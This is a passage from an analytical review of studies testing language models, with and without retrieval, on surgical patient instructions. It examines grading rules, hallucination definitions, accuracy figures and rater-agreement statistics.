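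A generous grader could mark all six items right, while a strict one could mark only two right, rejecting the midnight rule, the diabetes medicines, the vague line on glucose and the missing referral. Ke and colleagues report totals for each item but not the marks for this answer. The totals suggest fairly generous grading. GPT-4 with retrieval passed on fasting in 55 of 56 answers and on delay in all 56, so if this answer was among them, it passed on delay and very probably on fasting. The total for conditions to improve was lower, at 47 of 56.

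The second paper includes another GPT-4 answer to the same scenario, using international guidelines. Its fasting times match the key. It includes instructions to continue the inhaler as needed but omits bringing it, which is all the key requires under medicines, and it again includes instructions for diabetes medicines. If graders accept "monitor blood glucose levels closely" as the blood sugar test, the answer covers three of the four parts for the healthcare team (the bed, the breathing machine and the test) and misses only the morning slot. Such an answer should pass at 75% and fail at 85%, which makes the identical odds ratios even harder to believe.

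### What counts as a hallucination

In work on language models, a hallucination is usually something the model invents or states without support. The Singapore studies use the word more loosely. In the first, the team labelled an answer "wrong (hallucination)" if it contained either a hallucination or a significant medical error. In the second, any response with a critical medical error counted as a "Hallucination".

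The second study's most reassuring result, a hallucination rate of 0% for GPT-4 with international guidelines, therefore means only that the graders found no critical medical errors in the items they checked. GPT-4 could still have invented details, and the printed answer from this system gives instructions for medicines that aren't in the case. The study's definition of hallucination is broader than the usual one in that it includes doses miscopied from a real guideline, but narrower in that it excludes inventions the graders consider harmless. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the clinically relevant parts of the output.

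The same system failed on medicines in 9% of its answers, or about five of 56. None of these counted as a hallucination, so the graders must have scored all five below 75% but not critically wrong. A wrong dose is one of the paper's examples of a critical error, so it would help to see what those answers got wrong. The doctors' hallucination rate is given as "NA", so the study can't show whether GPT-4 made fewer critical errors than the doctors did.

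Other researchers use "hallucination" in a similar way. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, a radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of answers from a small Llama model and in none after the researchers added retrieval. The hallucinations were typically wrong doses of contrast dye or mistakes about which patients shouldn't have it.

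In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had models write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and two doctors checked every sentence. A sentence in the note with no support in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and relevant information in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an omission. The doctors then graded each error as major or minor. By this definition, the line about holding diabetes medicines is a hallucination whether or not it could hurt anyone.

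Their method would need a small change for a system with retrieval, because graders would have to check facts about the patient against the case and recommendations against the guidelines. The diabetes medicines fail the first check because they are not on the sinus patient's drug list in the case. GPT-4's reference to an enhanced-recovery protocol for sleep apnoea fails the second because the guideline store has no such document.

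The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Those sentences came from 450 notes, so if no note had more than one, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination. A doctor who signs whole notes would care more about the second figure. The Singapore studies counted items of advice, so their rates have different numerators and denominators from the 1.47%.

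### The S.C.O.R.E. scale

The second Singapore study also rated GPT-4 from 1 to 5 on safety, consensus, objectivity, reproducibility and explainability, using a scale called S.C.O.R.E. Tan, Elangovan and colleagues (2024) developed the scale in *A Proposed S.C.O.R.E. Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* because automatic measures of text similarity work badly on medical answers. ROUGE-1, for example, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. "Do not take metformin on the morning of surgery" contains every word of "take metformin on the morning of surgery", so it would score highly against that reference despite meaning the opposite.

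Tan and colleagues showed the reverse problem in a pilot where GPT-4o answered patients' questions about eye conditions and medicines. Its ROUGE-1 scores were about 0.25 out of 1, but two clinicians gave it average ratings between 4.2 and 5 out of 5. One answer, which wrongly listed poor colour vision and gaps in the visual field as common symptoms of diabetic eye disease, got a 3 for consensus. The pilot shows that the rating scale can detect this kind of clinical mistake, but it was small, and both clinicians had helped create the scale.

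In the Singapore study, two senior anaesthetists rated GPT-4 with international guidelines on all 14 scenarios, looking at four repeated answers for each.

| Quality | What the grader rates | First grader | Second grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No hallucinated or misleading information | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Consensus | Accurate and in line with clinical consensus | 4.86 | 4.64 | 4.75 |
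| Objectivity | No bias against a condition, device or group | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Reproducibility | Consistent when the question is repeated | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| Explainability | Gives reasons and supporting information | 4.36 | 4.43 | 4.39 |

The safety rating offers limited reassurance because its definition covers misleading content but not missing content. The same system failed on conditions to improve in 29% of its answers, yet it could still score well on safety if the graders didn't consider absent advice a safety problem. A high reproducibility score doesn't show that an answer is correct. The hospital's PEACH chatbot gave the same wrong advice about empagliflozin every time the team asked, and could have earned a 5 for reproducibility.

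Averages can also hide rare dangerous answers. If a share p of answers are dangerous and score 1, and the rest score 5, the mean is 5 − 4p. A mean of 4.93 out of 5 would then correspond to a p of 0.0175, or about one dangerous answer in 57. A clinic that saw 57 patients a week would have about one such answer a week.

With only 14 scenarios, the graders' individual scores can be partly worked out from their means. All ten means match a whole number divided by 14, which fits one score per scenario. For safety, a mean of 4.93 gives a total of 69 out of 70, so each grader must have given thirteen 5s and one 4. But each score covered four answers, so a grader who saw three safe answers and one worrying one might have given a 4. The second grader's 4.71 for reproducibility could mean ten 5s and four 4s, or thirteen 5s and a single 1. Reporting the number of low scores next to the mean would resolve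 this with little extra effort.

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of ChatGPT in consultations about consent to treatment, physicians gave the version with retrieval average scores between 4.6 and 5.0 in every category, including accuracy. But they also found hallucinations in 5 of its 52 answers. For four of those five, the documents supplied to the model had no information on the question.

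### Paired questions in a study of prescriptions

Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, tested instructions that tell patients how to take their medicines. The team wants to add plain instructions of this kind to the prescribing function of the electronic record used in Brazil's public health system. They built a simulator with 16 cases, each needing one drug. A doctor, nurse or dentist wrote the prescription, and one of three systems then generated the instructions: ChatGPT-4.0, Llama 3.1-8B, or the same Llama model with retrieval from official patient leaflets. Sixty-two evaluators, who didn't know which system had produced the text, completed 198 evaluations, 66 for each system.

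Evaluators had no answer key. They rated ten statements from 1 to 5, with one favourable and one unfavourable statement for each of five qualities. The table gives the average ratings, where high numbers are good for favourable statements and bad for unfavourable ones.

| Statement about the instructions | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adequacy:** correct and in line with accepted practice | 4.45 | 3.80 | 4.23 |
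| Harmful or incorrect information | 1.64 | 2.41 | 1.98 |
| **Completeness:** covered what matters for correct use | 4.45 | 3.67 | 4.32 |
| Not enough information for correct use | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.38 |
| **Clarity:** clear enough for the patient to follow | 4.33 | 3.50 | 3.98 |
| Disorganised and hard to understand | 1.65 | 2.56 | 2.21 |
| **Simple language:** accessible to the patient | 4.64 | 3.62 | 3.83 |
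| Too much technical information | 1.59 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| **Usefulness:** a useful addition to the prescription | 4.30 | 3.64 | 4.05 |
| Did not improve the prescription | 2.35 | 2.97 | 2.62 |

To combine the ratings, the team turned the unfavourable ones around and gave each quality a weight w: 2 for adequacy, 1.5 each for clarity and usefulness, and 1 each for completeness and simple language. With p for the rating of the favourable statement and n for the unfavourable one, the overall score is:

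score = 100/56 × Σ w × [(p − 1) + (5 − n)]

Each pair contributes between 0 and 8 points before weighting, and the highest weighted total is 56. The pairs guard against evaluators who agree with everything. An evaluator who ticked 5 for all ten statements would produce a score of 50, but the score would be 100 if all ten statements were favourable. However, a tired evaluator who misreads an unfavourable statement lowers the score of a good answer.

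The median scores were 88.4 for ChatGPT-4.0, 79.9 for Llama with retrieval and 66.5 for Llama alone. ChatGPT-4.0 was clearly better than Llama alone, while Llama with retrieval didn't differ significantly from either. Retrieval seems to have helped most with completeness, where the combined rating rose from 4.94 to 5.94 out of 8. It barely changed the rating for simple language (5.41 and 5.44, against 7.05 for ChatGPT-4.0), perhaps because Llama picked up technical vocabulary from the leaflets.

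Evaluators also recorded errors of four kinds, and these give a much less favourable picture.

| Error found, out of 66 evaluations | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to incorrect use of the medicine | 15 (22.7%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6.1%) | 23 (34.8%) | 11 (16.7%) |
| Factual but not medical | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (15.2%) | 5 (7.6%) |
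| Unrelated or meaningless ("hallucination") | 7 (10.6%) | 9 (13.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The paper prints 22.8% for both Llama systems in the first row, but 19 out of 66 is 28.8%. Evaluators thought that more than a fifth of even the best system's sets of instructions could lead a patient to misuse the medicine. Reis and colleagues count only unrelated or meaningless text as hallucination, which gives ChatGPT-4.0 a rate of 10.6%. If they had also counted serious medical errors, as the Singapore team did, the rate could have been more than twice as high.

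The median overall score can be 88.4 despite so many errors partly because good qualities make up for bad ones. Suppose an evaluator finds instructions entirely wrong and harmful but clear, complete, simply written and useful. They lose all 16 points for adequacy but keep the other 40 and score 71, which is above the median for Llama alone. An evaluator would probably not call harmful instructions useful, but even with no points for usefulness they would score 50. The Singapore rule has its faults, but these instructions would have failed outright under it.

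## The accuracy figures and what each study measured

Under the Singapore pass mark, GPT-4 with retrieval passed 307 of 336 items and the junior doctors passed 290. Both totals come from only 14 patient scenarios. In their first study, Ke and colleagues asked for six items per scenario, so one complete set has 84 answers. Four doctors with one to five years' experience in anaesthesia each completed a set, making 336 answers. GPT-4 with retrieval also has 336, evidently because the team ran it four times, while every other model has 84.

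### The first Singapore study, item by item

| Item | Junior doctors | GPT-4 with retrieval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | 56/56 (100%) | 55/56 (98.2%) | 14/14 (100%) |
| Carbohydrate drink | 42/56 (75.0%) | 46/56 (82.1%) | 12/14 (85.7%) |
| Medicines | 55/56 (98.2%) | 52/56 (92.9%) | 12/14 (85.7%) |
| Healthcare team | 48/56 (85.7%) | 51/56 (91.1%) | 11/14 (78.6%) |
| Conditions to improve | 38/56 (67.9%) | 47/56 (83.9%) | 7/14 (50.0%) |
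| Whether to delay | 51/56 (91.1%) | 56/56 (100%) | 12/14 (85.7%) |
| **Total** | **290/336 (86.3%)** | **307/336 (91.4%)** | **68/84 (81.0%)** |

The paper prints 80.1% for GPT-4 alone, but 68 out of 84 is 81.0%.

GPT-4 with retrieval gave 17 more correct answers than the doctors, and 14 of those came from the last two items. The doctors did slightly better on medicines and fasting. The gap therefore mostly reflects how often junior doctors missed a condition that needed treatment or an operation that should wait. These two items also overlap. For the woman with sinus trouble, the answer key requires both a referral and a delay because of her diabetes, so a doctor who overlooks her HbA1c loses both marks.

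The total weights every item equally, so a mistake about the carbohydrate drink counts as much as sending an unfit patient to surgery. A hospital that cared mainly about medicines could use the same table to argue for the doctors, who scored 98% on medicines, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

Retrieval raised GPT-4's total by about ten percentage points. More than half of the net gain came from the item "conditions to improve", where correct answers rose from 50% to 84%. A local guideline should help most with this item, because it can specify which test results need action and which team should act.

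Smaller models gained much less. The table shows how many of the 84 answers each model got right, and how many the graders marked as containing a hallucination or a serious medical error.

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with retrieval | Serious errors alone | Serious errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59 (70.2%) | 64 (76.2%) | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 68 (81.0%) | 307 of 336 (91.4%) | 1 | 4 of 336 |
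| Llama2-7B | 52 (61.9%) | 53 (63.1%) | 10 | 7 |
| Llama2-13B | 50 (59.5%) | 46 (54.8%) | 13 | 16 |

Llama2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, did worse with the guidelines than without them. One possible reason is that the ten passages didn't fit, since Llama 2 models can take in only about 4,000 tokens at once. A weak model may also have trouble finding the two relevant sentences in several pages of protocol.

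*Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, a 2026 rheumatology study, found the opposite pattern. Small models benefited most consistently from retrieval, and large ones gained less because they started from a higher level. But the study counted a 70-billion-parameter model as small, and that model is more than five times the size of Llama2-13B. The two results are compatible if a model needs a certain level of ability to use retrieved text, but gains less from it once it can answer most questions without it.

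### The second Singapore study: a different headline

In the second study, Ke and colleagues tested each of ten models alone, with the hospital's 35 documents, and with 23 international ones. The term "international guidelines" fits the second set only loosely, because eleven are articles from UpToDate, a commercial reference work for doctors, and at least two others come from single American institutions.

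The main outcome was fitness for surgery. GPT-4 with the international documents was right in 96.4% of its answers, and eight doctors were right in 86.6% of theirs. On the other five items together, GPT-4 got 233 of 280 answers right (83%), and the doctors got 226 of 280 right (81%).

| Item | Doctors | GPT-4, no guidelines | GPT-4, local | GPT-4, international | GPT-4o, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
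| Fitness for surgery | 86.6% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 85.7% |
| Fasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carbohydrate drink | 71% | 79% | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| Medicines | 98% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Healthcare team | 79% | 86% | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Conditions to improve | 55% | 71% | 64% | 71% | 86% |
| **All except fitness** | **81%** | **86%** | **83%** | **83%** | **90%** |

The best performer differed by item. GPT-4 with international guidelines was best on fitness but worse than the doctors on medicines. On the other five items together, GPT-4 did slightly better without guidelines than with them, and GPT-4o with the local guidelines beat every version of GPT-4. In the first study, retrieval greatly improved scores on the item on conditions to improve, but that gain did not recur here. GPT-4 scored 64% on that item with the local guidelines and 71% without guidelines.

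The two papers also lead with different outcomes. Both name fitness for surgery as the primary objective, but the first abstract gives the total for all six items, 91.4% against 86.3%, while the second leads with fitness alone, at 96.4%. The first paper's fitness figures were 100% against 91.1%, and the second paper's averages across all six items were about 85% against 82%. Either choice is defensible, since fitness is probably the most consequential decision and a total covers more of the work. But a reader who sees 96.4% in an abstract about "preoperative instructions" could easily assume that it describes the instructions, when it describes one yes-or-no decision.

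The medicines scores don't fully reflect how complete the answers were. One patient took an epilepsy drug and two painkillers, paracetamol and tramadol. Ke and colleagues present it as an advantage of the GPT-4 models that they gave day-of-surgery instructions for all three drugs, while most of the doctors left out the painkillers. But the doctors scored 98%, which means that only one of their 56 answers on medicines failed. The graders must therefore have passed most of the answers that omitted the painkillers, so the models' more complete instructions for this patient did not raise their score.

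Ke and colleagues ran all the set-ups, picked GPT-4 with international guidelines as the best at 92.9%, and then ran it four more times on the same cases. Five other set-ups had the same score: GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with local guidelines, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each with international guidelines, and Llama3-70B alone. The team didn't rerun these five, any of which might have reached 96% with four more runs.

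The doctors' figure combines the results of four junior doctors and four senior anaesthetists. In the first study, the junior doctors were right about delay in 51 of 56 answers. If they did equally well in the second, the senior anaesthetists must have got about 46 of 56 right, or 82%. The three who worked abroad may have applied their own hospitals' thresholds, which is a likelier explanation than experience making doctors worse at this.

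Ke and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval generalises across local and international guidelines holds for GPT-4, but not for the ten models as a group. With the international documents, four models improved on fitness, two stayed the same and four got worse. Llama2-13B fell from 78.6% to 28.6%, and even Llama3-70B, which had tied with GPT-4 when neither had guidelines, dropped to 71.4%. With the local documents, two models improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding its protocols will help the model it uses.

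### Questions that patients ask after surgery

The Singapore cases are full clinic notes, but a patient at home is more likely to ask a short question, such as when she can shower or drive. A team at the Mayo Clinic in Florida has published two tests that use questions like these.

*The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) tested AIVA, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. AIVA searches handouts that physicians wrote on 20 recovery topics. It finds ten passages, gives the best three to the model, and withholds an answer if any sentence in it lacks support in those passages.

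Of the 250 test questions, 200 were about recovery, 40 had nothing to do with medicine, and 10 described emergencies. Three physicians compared each answer with a reference answer by two senior colleagues, and the majority decided whether the answer was right. AIVA got 246 right, or 98.4%. It declined all the irrelevant questions and flagged all the emergencies, so its score on the recovery questions was 196 out of 200, or 98.0%.

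The four errors concerned physical activity, return to work, bathing, and travel or driving. Haider and colleagues describe them as incomplete answers, such as general advice that left out warning symptoms, and the physicians thought none was likely to cause much harm. All four topics involve when a patient can resume an activity, and the right answer depends heavily on the operation she had.

The test had no comparator, so it can't show how much of the 98% was due to the handouts and safety checks. Gemini might have answered most of the questions correctly without them. Real patients are also more likely to ask a medical question outside the 20 topics than one that has nothing to do with medicine, and the medical question is harder to recognise as out of scope.

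Much of the same team then ran a test that did have a comparator. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026) compares four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline received only the question. The researchers fine-tuned the second version, training it further on 450 questions with expert answers. The third retrieved information from about 360 pages of patient education material, and the fourth combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Three clinical experts marked each answer right or wrong without being told which version had written it.

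| Version | Clinical questions right (of 120) | Unrelated questions declined (of 30) | Overall (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 102 (85.0%) | 0 | 102 (68.0%) |
| Fine-tuned | 109 (90.8%) | 30 | 139 (92.7%) |
| Retrieval | 110 (91.7%) | 27 | 137 (91.3%) |
| Both | 116 (96.7%) | 30 | 146 (97.3%) |

The combined version beat the baseline by 44 answers, 14 on clinical questions and 30 from declining questions that had nothing to do with surgery. The baseline had no instruction to decline anything, so it answered all 30, and the graders marked every one as a failure. The other versions had instructions to decline such questions and set phrases for doing so. The gap between 68% and 97.3% in the abstract is therefore largely due to the difference in prompts.

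Some of those 14 may also come from the prompt. The 120 clinical questions included 20 emergencies, for which the three enhanced versions had scripted advice. All 20, along with the 30 unrelated questions, appeared word for word in the set the researchers used to choose their settings, but the 100 routine questions did not. A score for those 100 alone would best measure what fine-tuning and retrieval added, but the published accuracy figures combine them with the emergencies.

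The baseline's answers averaged 562 words and those of the three enhanced versions between 105 and 145, so an expert could probably guess which answers came from the baseline. Longer answers also have more room for errors. On the 93 questions where the experts agreed about all four versions, the enhanced versions scored between 94.6% and 97.8%, so the advantage of combining the methods looks small.

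Both Mayo studies report a precision of 100%, which is easy to misread. Precision here is

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

where TP is the number of clinical questions answered correctly and FP is the number of unrelated questions that the system answered when it should have declined. A wrong answer to a clinical question appears in neither term. It counts as a false negative, which lowers a different measure, recall. The combined version gave four wrong clinical answers and still had a precision of 116/116. A reader would naturally take 100% precision to mean that all the advice was right. By that meaning, the figure would be 116 out of 120, or 96.7%.

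The retrieval version in the second study scored 91.7% on clinical questions, while AIVA, which used an older Gemini model, scored 98.0%. The questions and reference answers were different, and only AIVA checked each sentence before replying, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer system was worse. But the same team got these scores from two broadly similar systems, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a difference of a few points between systems from separate hospitals.

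### A harder test: specialist questions in German

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) reported much lower scores in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*. They wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck and one on the treatment of acute stroke. Four models answered with five retrieved passages each, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also answered without retrieval. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers separately and settled their disagreements afterward. The neuroradiologist had also helped write the questions.

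| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 60 (70.6%) | 16 (18.8%) | 9 (10.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B with retrieval | 55 (64.7%) | 17 (20.0%) | 13 (15.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 49 (57.6%) | 23 (27.1%) | 13 (15.3%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B with retrieval | 48 (56.5%) | 22 (25.9%) | 15 (17.6%) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 17 (20.0%) | 40 (47.1%) | 28 (32.9%) |

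An "inaccurate" answer was incomplete or had minor errors that might confuse a doctor but wouldn't lead to a harmful decision. The scores depend heavily on whether such answers count as failures. GPT-4o-mini without retrieval got 20% of its answers fully right, but 67% were either fully right or "inaccurate" in this sense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures are 71% and 89%. Some of the inaccurate answers would probably have met the Singapore pass mark, so the German scores would be closer to the Singapore ones under the same rule.

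This is also the only one of the five studies that traces each wrong answer to a cause. Of the 50 wrong answers from the four models with retrieval, 40 occurred because the search didn't supply the right text. Some passages confused two treatments for a narrowed carotid artery, surgery to clear it and a stent to hold it open. Others came from tables that the software had made unreadable. In eight cases the model had the right passage but misused it, for instance by misreading the age limit for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain. The remaining two wrong answers were due to badly phrased questions.

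Vach and colleagues then compared search methods on another 384 questions, each written by a model from one passage of the guidelines. BM25, an older method that matches keywords and gives rare words more weight, found the right passage among its top five results 82.0% of the time. The OpenAI embedding model used in the main test found it 74.7% of the time. A keyword search can distinguish "stent" from "endarterectomy" even when an embedding places the two close together. The questions probably favour keyword search, though, because a model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. Patients don't have the guideline in front of them and would use other terms.

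The Mayo team combined the two approaches in its second study. Its search ranked each passage by

score = 0.4 × similarity in meaning + 0.6 × overlap in words

so that a passage had to contain the right terms as well as the right topic.

### The five studies side by side

| Study | Test set | Graders | Comparator | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues, first study | 14 cases, six items each | Expert panel | Four junior doctors; models without retrieval | Items passed | 91.4%, doctors 86.3% |
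| Ke and colleagues, second study | 14 cases, six items each | Five of the researchers took part | Eight doctors for fitness, four for the rest; models without retrieval | Fitness for surgery; five other items | 96.4%, doctors 86.6%; 83%, doctors 81% |
| Haider and colleagues | 250 questions, 200 of them clinical | Three physicians | None | Correct answer or correct refusal | 98.4% |
| *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* | 150 questions, 120 of them clinical | Three clinical experts | Same model with no additions | Correct clinical answer | 96.7% for the combined version, baseline 85.0% |
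| Vach and colleagues | 85 questions | Two specialists | GPT-4o-mini without retrieval | Fully correct answer | 70.6% for the best model; 57.6% and 20.0% for GPT-4o-mini with and without retrieval |

The Singapore study was the only one to compare models with doctors and the only one to use cases from real patients. Experts wrote the Mayo and German questions, with correct spelling and one topic at a time. The highest score in the table, 98.4%, comes from the only study without a comparator, and the lowest scores come from the study with the most specialised questions. A ranking of the systems by these percentages would mostly reflect how difficult each test was.

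For the same reason, an average across studies would mean little. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 scoping review of such systems in health care, describes studies that vary in design, outcomes and reporting. There are now enough studies of surgical instructions for a separate systematic review, *Effectiveness of large language models in preoperative and discharge education* (Wang, Ma and Piao, 2026), which organises them around an evaluation framework.

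### Old models in new papers

The GPT-4 figures are out of date. GPT-4 was already two years old when Ke and colleagues published their second study in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, and newer models have since replaced it. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every evaluation. Those tests did not cover preoperative instructions. Still, if general models now beat a tool built on UpToDate, a store of UpToDate articles like the one in the second Singapore study would probably help them less than it could help older models. Local protocols would still be useful, because a model cannot work out from general medical knowledge which team at a particular hospital takes diabetes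 referrals.

Evaluations of surgical instructions lag behind model releases. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* appeared in June 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two heart surgery experts rated the answers to seven common questions. ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot had a median of 4. With only seven questions, replacing two or three could change the ranking.

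In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (2026), eight plastic surgeons rated three chatbots on 40 questions about an operation that rebuilds the breast with tissue from the abdomen. As in the second Singapore study, which chatbot did best depended on the outcome measured. ChatGPT was the most accurate, Copilot was the most informative and made fewer problematic statements, and Gemini wrote the simplest text but was less accurate.

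Other researchers have models write a whole document, which is closer to what a hospital would give a patient. In *Evaluating the quality of large language model-generated preoperative patient education material*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had six models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, write leaflets for six kinds of surgery. Experts in each field rated the leaflets for accuracy and completeness. The researchers found that no model was best at everything and concluded that staff could use the drafts only after checking and supplementing them.

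Nagesh, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility evaluation of large language models in anesthesia-specific post-operative care instructions*, had four models write instructions for patients after a knee replacement. The instructions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o fully matched the reference standards, two sets of professional guidelines and UpToDate. This agreement is higher than any score in the table above, but it comes from one standard prompt about one operation, graded from 0 to 2. The researchers call the study a pilot, and it shows only that these models can write one good set of instructions.

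*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) has a more useful design for future tests. It uses 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer. One part compares a custom version of ChatGPT that had the guideline with other models that did not, so a difference could come from the model or from the guideline. The study therefore also tests each base model with and without the guideline, through the same search system. Any difference within a pair should then come from the retrieved text. Of the five main studies, both Singapore studies make this paired comparison for all their models, but with only 14 cases. Vach and colleagues make it for one of their four models, and the second Mayo study makes it for its only model but also changes the prompt.

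### What a reader needs to know about a figure

An accuracy figure describes one version of a model, with one prompt, at one time. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) warns that its findings describe answers from a defined period and aren't permanent rankings. For *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026), researchers spent five days collecting five chatbots' answers to 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common infection. They found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all five, but caution against treating this result as a stable measure of any chatbot's safety.

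Two reporting checklists ask researchers to record such details. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. TRIPOD-LLM extends an older checklist for prediction models to medical research with language models more generally. In *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (2026), a tutorial that applies CHART, the researchers documented the model's identifier, its intended use, the prompts, how they evaluated performance, what humans checked, and limitations specific to AI. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026), which tested advice for patients with gaps in their vision, also records the dates of testing and how the researchers accessed each model. It cites an earlier review that found these details reported very unevenly.

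The studies above show why four of the details matter.

The Mayo team gives exact model versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash-001 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-001. The Singapore papers use only "GPT4.0" and "GPT4", names that covered several releases. If another team repeated the Singapore tests and got a different score, it couldn't tell whether the model or something else had changed.

A study's date matters because companies withdraw models and update them, often under the same product name. The date also shows which guidelines were current, which is important for a drug such as semaglutide.

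The Mayo baseline scored 0 out of 30 on unrelated questions, which shows how much a missing instruction in the prompt can affect a score. Readers can check for such gaps only if the researchers publish the prompt, as the Singapore team did.

**Number of runs.** In the first Singapore study, GPT-4 with retrieval passed on fasting in 55 of 56 answers. If these came from four runs on 14 patients, one patient's fasting instructions passed three times and failed once, even at a temperature of zero. A single run would have given either 13 or 14 out of 14 and would not have shown that the result could vary.

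## How far expert raters agree, and whether a model can replace them

Clinicians can apply the same scoring rule differently. In the sinus case, a strict grader could mark two of GPT-4's six items correct, while a generous grader could mark all six correct. Before relying on an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know who graded the answers, whether the graders worked independently, and how often they agreed.

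### Who sits on a panel

In the studies described so far, two or three clinicians usually grade each answer. Larger panels, such as the eight plastic surgeons in the breast reconstruction study, are rarer. Most raters are doctors from the relevant specialty, though patients may be better at noticing sentences that laypeople would not understand.

When raters grade independently, a study can report how often they disagreed. If two raters mark 100 answers alone and differ on 12, readers know that about one answer in eight was open to dispute. If they discuss each answer until they agree, as the Singapore panel did with its answer key, the results no longer show those 12 disagreements. A majority vote also hides them. Discussion is still useful because it catches slips such as a misread dose. Raters can get both benefits if they grade alone, then discuss their answers, and publish how often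 they agreed before the discussion.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same mark. Its weakness is that raters sometimes agree by luck. Two people who pass or fail answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

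Suppose two raters mark 100 answers of mixed quality and then another 100 that are mostly good.

| | Mixed answers | Mostly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 45 | 89 |
| Only the first passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters fail | 45 | 1 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each rater passes half of the mixed answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. Each rater passes 94% of the mostly good answers, so chance agreement rises to 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, and kappa falls to (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11, although the raters still agree on 90 answers.

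Most tests of medical instructions resemble the second case, since the better systems pass more than 90% of items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside kappa for this reason.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as another remedy. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

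where π is the average share of answers that the raters pass. This estimate shrinks as the marks become more one-sided. For the mostly good answers it is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, which gives an AC1 of 0.89.

That figure can be too reassuring about safety. The two raters failed 11 of the mostly good answers between them, but both failed only one. If they had agreed on no failures and had both passed 90 answers, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would be −0.05. A hospital that needs its panel to find the rare dangerous answer should treat the low kappa as a warning. Researchers can avoid the dispute over statistics by reporting the four counts.

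For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = A / (A + (R + E)/k)

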